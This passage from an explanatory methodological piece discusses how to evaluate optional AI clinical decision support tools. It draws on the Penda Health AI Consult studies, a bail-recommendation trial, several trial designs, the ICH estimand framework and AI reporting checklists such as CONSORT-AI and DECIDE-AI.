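Penda Health changed AI Consult from a button to software that runs automatically, partly because clinicians used the button in only about 60 percent of visits. An internal review had also found many cases in which they did not act on correct, practical advice. Korom and colleagues describe how much the new version depended on timing. Penda first tried running the software when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Running it as the clinician left each key field gave the advice earlier, but in testing, clinicians started ignoring alerts when they were triggered too easily.

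Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, about half of whom had the automatic version. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance.

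The effect grew after an initial period, once Penda started actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. This suggests that even when advice is automatic, its effect depends on clinicians' willingness to use it. But Penda was also revising the software during that initial period, so the encouragement may not explain all of the growth.

The share of visits in which the software's first response included a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent in the AI group. Korom and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors before the software flagged them. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts, without changing the care they gave.

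A later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested how the automatic version affected patients. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without it. They added no incentives to use it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

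Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group, while at another only 90 of 675 were.

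The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent. Their best estimate is a reduction of five failures per 1,000 patients, roughly from 2.0 to 1.5 percent. Detecting that reliably would take more than 30,000 patients, using the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician, and the analysis included 9,347. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

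Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the AI. Together with the earlier study, this is fairly strong evidence that AI Consult improves what clinicians write down. It is weaker evidence that care improved, because the reviewers judged the same record that the software checks. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the language model.

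Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, both have a stake in the results. The first study had only one author who did not work for either company. The trial was more independent. Researchers from outside Penda led it, the Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. But three of its authors work for Penda, and two of them hold stock options in the company.

Clinicians in the trial usually did not fully follow the tool's advice, even when they could not avoid seeing it. The experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts, the tool's compulsory pop-ups, and rated 92 percent of the outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4 percent.

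A pop-up can raise the consultation rate to nearly 100 percent and still have a diluted effect, because clinicians may not follow the advice. These alerts would have about a fifth of their potential effect if only full compliance helped patients, and about half if partial compliance brought half the benefit.

Agweyu and colleagues also report a "per-protocol" odds ratio of 0.77, the same as their main result. For this analysis, they excluded only 33 visits, all from the control group, and counted every patient of a clinician with access as fully exposed to the AI, even if the clinician ignored it. This keeps the two groups comparable, but the result does not estimate the effect of the advice when clinicians follow it.

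## How to evaluate a tool whose use is optional

The effect a hospital needs to measure when it evaluates a diagnostic tool usually depends on the decision it has to make. If it is considering buying the tool, it needs to know the effect of giving clinicians access, since they will use the tool as they see fit. If it already has the tool and may make it compulsory, it needs to know what difference the output would make in the cases where clinicians now don't open it.

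| Decision | Effect it depends on | Design that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy or keep the tool | Effect of access, over all cases | Randomise access by clinician or site |
| Change when the output appears | Effect of showing it in the cases concerned | Randomise display case by case |
| Train clinicians or remind them to use it | Effect in the extra cases they would open | Randomise the training or reminder |
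| Require its use | Effect in cases they now leave unopened | Show the output in a random sample of those cases |

The International Council for Harmonisation's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline for drug trials, requires researchers to define the effect they want to estimate, the "estimand", before choosing a design. They must also decide how to treat events such as a patient stopping the drug. A "treatment policy" strategy counts every outcome whether or not the event happened, which corresponds to the effect of access to an optional tool. A "hypothetical" strategy estimates what would have happened without the event, as when a hospital wants to know the effect of making the tool compulsory. A "principal stratum" strategy, which corresponds to the effect of use, covers only the patients in whom the event would happen, or only those in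 whom it would not.

Because an optional tool's log already separates the cases where clinicians used it from those where they didn't, evaluators may be tempted to compare the two groups before deciding what question they want to answer.

### What to record

Whatever the design, researchers learn more from it if they record the same things about each case:

- that the case was eligible, even if nobody opened the tool
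- whether and when the clinician opened it
- the clinician's answer and confidence before that point
- the AI's output, even if nobody saw it
- the clinician's final answer

Evaluators also need to find out what was wrong with the patient, from a source independent of both the clinician and the AI.

A trial in a US court shows why it is worth storing a tool's output even when the user does not see it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Software recommended either cash bail or release without it in every case, but the judge saw the recommendation only in a random half. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases where the judge saw it and 69.9 percent of cases where the judge did not. An evaluator with a log of only the first group would conclude that the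 judge followed the software in about three-quarters of cases, although seeing the recommendation raised agreement by less than six percentage points.

Storing unseen output is harder with a chatbot, because its answer depends on what the clinician types. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) notes that users usually compose their input on the spot, so the same tool receives very different input from different users. If the clinician never asks a question, there is no answer to store. Researchers could have the software send a standard question built from the patient's record, but the answer may differ from the one this clinician would have received.

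### What unseen output can and cannot show

The well-calibrated clinician from the 100-case example is wrong about 7 of the 70 patients for whom she leaves the tool closed, and her usage log does not record these errors. If the software had run in the background without showing her its output, the stored results would differ from her judgment in about 15 of those 70 cases, including about 6 of her 7 errors.

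Given these counts, the effect of opening the tool could have ranged from a gain of 6 correct diagnoses, if she had changed her mind only when the AI was right, to a net loss of 3.5, if she had always accepted its answer. Silent output cannot show how she would have responded, because she never saw it.

Missed errors can be counted only if someone discovers them, and a doctor who confidently sends a patient home may never hear what happened next. Reviewers therefore need to check a random sample of cases in which the clinician didn't open the AI's advice, including some in which the AI agreed with the clinician, since both may have been wrong.

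It would also be hard to defend a hospital that stores a warning of possible cancer and lets nobody read it. One compromise is to have a reviewer read serious disagreements between the tool and the clinician soon after the clinician signs off. This preserves the clinician's original answer for the study, although the reviewer's intervention may partly affect the patient's later outcome.

### Randomising access by clinician or site

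In the simplest design, researchers give the tool to a random half of the clinicians who could use it. Those clinicians use it as they like, while the software runs for the rest without showing them its output. The researchers then compare outcomes over all eligible cases. This comparison measures the effect of access, including any spillover into cases where clinicians didn't open the tool.

The main drawback is the number of clinicians needed. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so 100 cases from one doctor provide less information than 100 cases from different doctors. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases needed by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per clinician and *ρ* measures how much results cluster. The 100-case example needed about 357 cases per group if every case was independent. With 100 cases per clinician and an invented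 *ρ* of 0.02, it needs about 1,064, or 11 clinicians per group. Randomising whole clinics stops colleagues with and without the tool from influencing each other, but with 1,000 cases per clinic and the same *ρ*, the example needs about 7,500 cases per group, from eight clinics.

A single average also hides change over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates a tool's "immediate" effect on someone who has never had it before from the "habituation" effect, which is the change in that effect with repeated exposure. The two add up to the overall effect. Suppose a tool adds 8 points at first, but the gain falls by 5 points as clinicians tire of its alerts. A trial would show a gain of 3 points, and a hospital might conclude that it needs a more accurate tool when it needs one with fewer alerts.

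Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that can separate a tool's immediate effect from habituation and from changes in clinicians' unaided work. Some clinicians have the tool throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates. On any given day, comparing new users with people who have never had the tool measures the immediate effect, and comparing long-standing users with new ones measures habituation. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether their unaided work has changed, which the Polish colonoscopy study tried to measure without random assignment. The estimates are less precise because the clinicians are spread over many small groups. In Wang and Baiocchi's review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour.

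### Randomising display case by case

In this design, the software computes an output for every case but shows it to the clinician only in randomly selected cases. Each clinician handles cases with and without the output, so differences in skill largely cancel out and a few clinicians can be enough. The Dane County trial of software recommendations to a judge needed only one court. It found that the recommendations did not clearly improve the judge's decisions, and that the software alone would have tended to do worse than the judge.

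Case-level randomisation also helps when nobody can learn the right answer for every patient. If doctors treat a possible infection and the patient recovers, nobody knows whether she would have recovered without treatment, so nobody can count the needless treatments. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that researchers can still measure how much the AI changes the number of errors.

| | Without AI | With AI |
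|---|---|---|
| Left untreated and stayed well | 660 | 690 |
| Left untreated and became seriously ill | 40 | 30 |
| Treated | 300 | 280 |

The AI prevented 10 missed infections. Because assignment was random, about the same number of patients in each group would have stayed well without treatment. Doctors with the AI left 30 more of these patients untreated, so they must have given about 30 fewer needless treatments, although the total is unknown. This holds only if the AI affects patients solely through the doctor's decision. It would fail if, for example, a doctor told a patient about the AI's warning and the patient took better care of herself as a result.

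When a tool is optional, randomising whether clinicians see its output removes their choice of when to use it. The trial then measures the average effect of seeing the output across all cases, including those for which they would never have opened the tool. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whether the tool is available and letting clinicians decide whether to use it.

In either version, a clinician's experience with the tool in some cases can affect how they handle later ones. Wang and Baiocchi show that the design gives biased results if clinicians come to trust the tool more, tire of its alerts or gradually learn when to believe it. An earlier analysis of the Dane County data found no such carry-over, though its test may have been too weak to detect it. Adding a group of clinicians who never have the tool would make the check more reliable, but would require recruiting more people.

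### Randomising encouragement

A hospital that has already given everyone the tool may be unwilling to take it away. It can still randomise encouragement to use the tool, such as a reminder, a training session or a quicker way to open it. Researchers give the encouragement to half the clinicians, compare outcomes over all cases in the two groups, and divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in usage rates.

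The answer applies only to the extra cases in which the encouragement leads clinicians to open the tool. For example, the training campaign led the well-calibrated clinician to also open the tool for 20 of the cases she was sure about, which lowered her overall accuracy by 1 point and raised her usage rate by 20 points. A trial of the campaign would therefore estimate an effect of −5 points per extra case. That is a good reason to stop the campaign, but not to scrap the tool, which still adds 25 points in the cases where she was already opening it.

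Encouragement trials also need many patients. A reminder that raises use from 30 to 40 percent changes whether clinicians use the tool in only one case in ten. Because the required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of that fraction, detecting a given benefit per case takes about 100 times as many cases as it would if the reminder changed tool use in every case. Such a trial may be practical only if the hospital collects usage and outcome data automatically.

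As in a trial of access, the division assumes that encouragement affects outcomes only through use of the tool. A training session that also teaches better diagnosis would violate this assumption. The division also assumes that encouragement never makes a clinician less likely to open the tool, though an irritating pop-up might do so. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) similarly assume that advice can only move people towards the recommended action.

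### Showing the output in cases left unopened

To find out whether clinicians are right to leave the tool closed, researchers have to show them its output in some of the cases where they did. The order of the steps matters:

1. The clinician records her answer and her confidence.
2. She chooses whether to open the tool.
3. The software makes a random draw. If she declined, it shows the output anyway in one case in five. If she asked for it, it withholds the output in one case in five.
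4. She gives a final answer, with the same chance to reconsider whether or not she saw the output.

ICH warns against comparing groups of patients defined by what they did after randomisation, because the groups may differ in other ways. This design avoids the problem because the clinician chooses whether to use the tool before the case is randomised. Her choice is therefore a baseline characteristic, like the patient's age, and among cases where she made the same choice, those with and without the tool's output are alike on average.

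The figures below are invented and cover 10,000 cases.

| Clinician's choice | AI's output | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to open the tool | Shown | 2,400 | 80% |
| Asked to open the tool | Withheld | 600 | 60% |
| Declined | Shown anyway | 1,400 | 90% |
| Declined | Not shown | 5,600 | 88% |

The output raises accuracy by 20 points, give or take about 4, when clinicians asked for it, and by 2 points, give or take a little under 2, when they declined it. These margins treat every case as independent, so the real ones would be wider. Simply comparing the first and last rows would have made the tool appear to lower accuracy by 8 points.

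If clinicians consult the tool in 30 percent of cases and it raises their diagnostic accuracy by 20 percentage points in those cases, optional use raises accuracy over all cases by 0.30 × 20 = 6 points, assuming no spillover. If the tool would raise accuracy by 2 points in the remaining cases, showing its output every time would add another 0.70 × 2 = 1.4 points. That is one more correct diagnosis for every five consultations clinicians choose, and one for every 50 extra consultations under a compulsory rule. Whether one more correct diagnosis is worth 50 consultations depends on how long each consultation takes and how serious the missed diseases are.

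The recorded first answers show where the small gain comes from. Suppose clinicians declined the tool in 1,400 cases but saw its output anyway, and their first answers were wrong in 168 of them. The AI rightly contradicted 126 of these wrong answers, and clinicians corrected 56. It also wrongly contradicted 140 correct answers, and clinicians abandoned 28. The net gain is 28 cases, or 2 percentage points. Running the tool without showing clinicians its output would have revealed how often it rightly or wrongly contradicted them, but not how often they changed their answers in response. Since clinicians kept more than half of the wrong answers that the AI contradicted, teaching them how to handle disagreements might achieve more than making the tool compulsory.

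Withholding output from a clinician who has asked for it is the hardest part of the study design to justify. It is defensible only while nobody knows whether the tool helps, and probably not at all in an emergency. Researchers can leave this step out and still learn about cases where the clinician didn't open the tool. For cases where she did, they would have to compare her first and final answers, which mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of reconsidering the case.

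### When the measurement changes the behaviour

A doctor who has to state her confidence may notice that she is less sure than she thought, and open the tool more often than she otherwise would. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly assigning which clinicians are asked. If those who must answer open the tool in 35 percent of cases and the others in 25 percent, the question has changed the behaviour under study. Asking for a single tap on a short scale, in a random sample of cases, would disturb clinicians less than a form for every patient.

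Asking for a first answer also makes the clinician look at the case twice. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies of radiologists reading scans with and without AI. In four of them, the radiologists gave an answer and then immediately revised it with the AI's help, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The design above therefore gives everyone a chance to reconsider.

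Compulsory display also causes errors, because clinicians sometimes accept wrong advice, as Jabbour and colleagues found. A trial that displays the output at random includes these errors in its results, because they lower accuracy in the cases where the output appears unrequested. A harder problem is that clinicians may respond differently to an occasional unrequested output than to one that appears every time. They may read it with unusual care, or take it as a hint that they have missed something. Telling them that the display is random should make them less likely to take it as a hint. Their attention may still fade once the output appears every time, so a hospital that makes the tool compulsory based on such a trial should introduce it in stages and keep measuring its effect.

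### Is the effect of access enough?

Trial researchers distinguish "pragmatic" trials, which test a treatment as people would ordinarily use it, from "explanatory" trials, which test what it can do under controlled conditions. On the pragmatic view, most of these methods are unnecessary, because clinicians at a hospital that buys access will use the tool unevenly, and what matters is whether patients benefit from it when they do.

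The case for this view is strong, partly because even such basic evidence is scarce. In an April 2026 *Nature Medicine* commentary, *Is AI actually improving healthcare?*, Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto argued that researchers have seldom tested whether medical AI benefits patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they wrote that most studies measure how algorithms perform on past or tightly controlled data, and that accuracy on such data does not guarantee that a tool will be adopted or effective. They also suggested that research funding may favour novelty over evaluation. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, of 20 studies with evaluation data, eight had tested the tool live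 or prospectively and seven relied only on past data.

ICH's advice tends to support the same approach. It warns that preventing events that would normally happen in practice makes a trial less relevant, which is a good reason not to force clinicians to open an optional tool just to get a larger effect. It adds that regulators may find treatment-policy results more acceptable when the alternatives rest on doubtful assumptions. Fleming (2025) goes further and regrets that many trials since the addendum have proposed hypothetical or principal-stratum analyses for their main results.

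The effect of giving clinicians access to a tool depends on how often they use it, so a result from one hospital may not hold at another. Suppose a trial finds a gain of 6 points in a hospital where clinicians open the tool for 30 percent of patients. Another hospital, where the tool takes longer to load and clinicians open it for 10 percent, might gain only 2. Staff there could not have predicted the smaller gain without knowing the trial's usage rate. A null result reported without the usage rate is even less useful, as shown by the emergency department study of SHAKED, in which use of the tool fell by more than half within a month.

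The two approaches work well together. The main result can be the effect of access on patients, with nobody pressed to use the tool, while the software records both use and output that clinicians don't see. Researchers can then show unrequested output to a separate group of clinicians, so that it does not alter the main comparison. They should avoid choosing the more favorable of the two results after seeing both.

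### What the reporting guidelines require

Reporting checklists cover some of what is needed to evaluate an optional tool. DECIDE-AI, published in May 2022, is for small, early studies of AI decision support in live care. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it in full. Under item 10a, researchers report users' exposure to the system, how many times they used it and how closely they kept to the intended use. Under item 12, they report users' agreement with the AI, their reasons for departing from its advice and any changes of mind. Neither item explicitly requires the number of eligible cases, so a study could report 400 uses without revealing whether there were 500 eligible cases or 5,000.

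None of the 19 glaucoma studies that Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues examined reported item 10a, but this overstates the problem, because many predate the checklist and several, judging by their titles, compared algorithms without giving one to clinicians. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a review of clinical evaluations, is only slightly more encouraging. The studies it covers reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items, and only a third assessed whether users agreed with the AI.

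CONSORT-AI is the relevant checklist for randomised trials, published by Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Item 5(vi) requires an explanation of how the AI's output contributed to decisions, including any departure from the protocol. None of the checklist's 14 items covers how often clinicians opened the tool.

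Compliance with item 5(vi) can therefore look better than it is. A report could meet the item by describing what clinicians were supposed to do with the tool's output and what training they had, without counting the cases in which they never looked at the output. Ko and colleagues checked 74 reports of trials of generative AI in medicine, only nine of which cited CONSORT-AI. About half met the item in full, including all 23 on tools for clinicians.

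The general checklist for reporting trials has since become better suited to optional tools. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) added an item on how the treatment was actually delivered, including whether participants adhered to it. Poor reporting prompted the change, and AI trials have the same problem. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 111 trials in which only 46 percent reported adherence.

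Clinicians are free to ignore the tool, so "adherence" is an awkward word for their use of it. ICH's addendum suggests a better approach. Although written for medicines, it allows researchers to define a treatment as including a second drug "as required". A trial could likewise define its treatment as access to the AI, with use at the clinician's discretion. A clinician who left the tool closed would then still be following the treatment as defined.

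Non-use may then go unreported. A working group on estimands, EIWG (2025), has asked ICH to clarify how many such events a trial must name in advance, and notes that a treatment-policy analysis can cover events that nobody has identified. ICH recommends supplementing such an analysis with figures on each event, for example the share of patients in each group who took extra medication. For an optional diagnostic tool, the equivalent is the usage rate in each group, including the control group's use of any similar tools.
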